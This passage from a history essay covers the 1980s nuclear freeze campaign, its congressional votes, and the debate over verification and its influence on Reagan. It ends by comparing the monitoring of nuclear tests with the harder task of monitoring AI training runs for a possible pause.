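Congress was slower. In March 1982 Senators Edward Kennedy and Mark Hatfield introduced a resolution that asked the two countries to "decide when and how to achieve" a freeze, which left the hard questions to the negotiators. In August the House of Representatives rejected a similar resolution by 204 votes to 202. The November elections helped, because more of the new House members supported a freeze. The Christian Science Monitor's *A strong vote for nuclear freeze* (1982) reported a CBS count that put support at 55% among new members and 49% among those already there. In May 1983, after seven weeks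 of debate, the House passed a version by 278 to 149, with an added clause that would end the freeze if arms reductions did not follow within a set period. Three weeks later the House voted for money to develop the MX, a new nuclear missile. The Senate set the freeze aside that October by 58 votes to 40.

### Whether the freeze was too simple

Critics thought nobody could negotiate from such a short text. Satellites could count missile silos and seismometers could detect tests, but the *Call* did not explain how to check what factories were producing. The Heritage Foundation's *The Hard Facts the Nuclear Freeze Ignores* called the freeze "a false answer". Reagan's supporters also objected that a freeze would preserve the Soviet missiles aimed at Western Europe and stop the United States from deploying its own in response.

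Forsberg answered some of this in late 1982 in *Bilateral nuclear-weapon freeze*, an article for *Scientific American*. She argued that a complete freeze would be easier to verify than a partial one, and she allowed some factories to keep working under special safeguards so that ageing weapons could be dealt with. The argument makes sense, because if a country may build no new missiles, an inspector who finds one doesn't have to work out whether it is over a limit. But the campaign had already grown large by the time the article came out.

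The campaign's defenders think it grew because it was simple. Ordinary people could understand the demand and vote on it without help from experts, and because it bound both sides, it met the most obvious objection. Congressman Edward Markey later said that the campaign had turned education into "political muscle at the ballot box". But its electoral influence had limits. In the 1984 presidential election, Walter Mondale supported a freeze and lost 49 states to Reagan, who opposed it.

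Historians disagree about the freeze campaign's effect on policy. Lawrence Wittner, in *The Nuclear Freeze and Its Impact*, gives the movement much of the credit for Reagan's turn towards arms control. In April 1982, a month after the resolution reached Congress, Reagan began saying that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought". Paul Lettow, who studied Reagan's papers, argues that Reagan had wanted to abolish nuclear weapons long before then. David Meyer, a sociologist, thinks politicians weakened the movement by adopting a milder version of its demand. The timing fits Wittner's view that the movement changed Reagan's language in 1982 better than it fits the idea that the movement led to the missile treaty of 1987, which also needed a new Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev. That treaty eliminated the missiles in Europe on both sides, which a freeze would not have done, and it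 had detailed rules for inspection.

The freeze campaign and the seismologists worked on different obstacles. The campaign won millions of votes but had no agreement for officials to sign, while the seismologists had a usable monitoring system but could not make governments want it. The two efforts came closest to combining in 1992, when Hatfield helped write a law that stopped American nuclear tests for nine months and restricted them afterwards. The United States has not tested since, but the law covered only testing, the part of the freeze that was easiest to check from a distance.

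### How nuclear testing differs from AI

A nuclear explosion shakes the ground thousands of kilometres away, so countries could monitor one another's tests for decades without admitting inspectors. An AI training run produces no such signal, and most of the proposed checks require access to buildings, chips or records. Nuclear tests also became easier to monitor as seismologists learned to detect smaller explosions, whereas algorithmic progress makes AI training harder to monitor by reducing the computing power needed to reach a given capability.

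Governments controlled all nuclear tests, so Eisenhower could stop American testing with an announcement, and no company lost customers as a result. A president who wanted to pause AI development would need power over the private companies doing it.

A missed nuclear test also does limited harm. Liang cites a National Academies report that found secret tests below 100 tons could help with safety checks and some simple low-yield weapons. No country could take over the world with such tests, so a network that misses very small explosions may be good enough. But if a secret AI project could produce superintelligence, missing one might be disastrous.

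By the time the United States stopped testing, it had carried out more than 1,000 tests and developed the weapons it most wanted. A test ban let the leading powers keep their weapons and made it harder for others to catch up, which was one reason India objected. An AI pause, by contrast, would ask the leading companies to stop before they had the systems they are racing to build.
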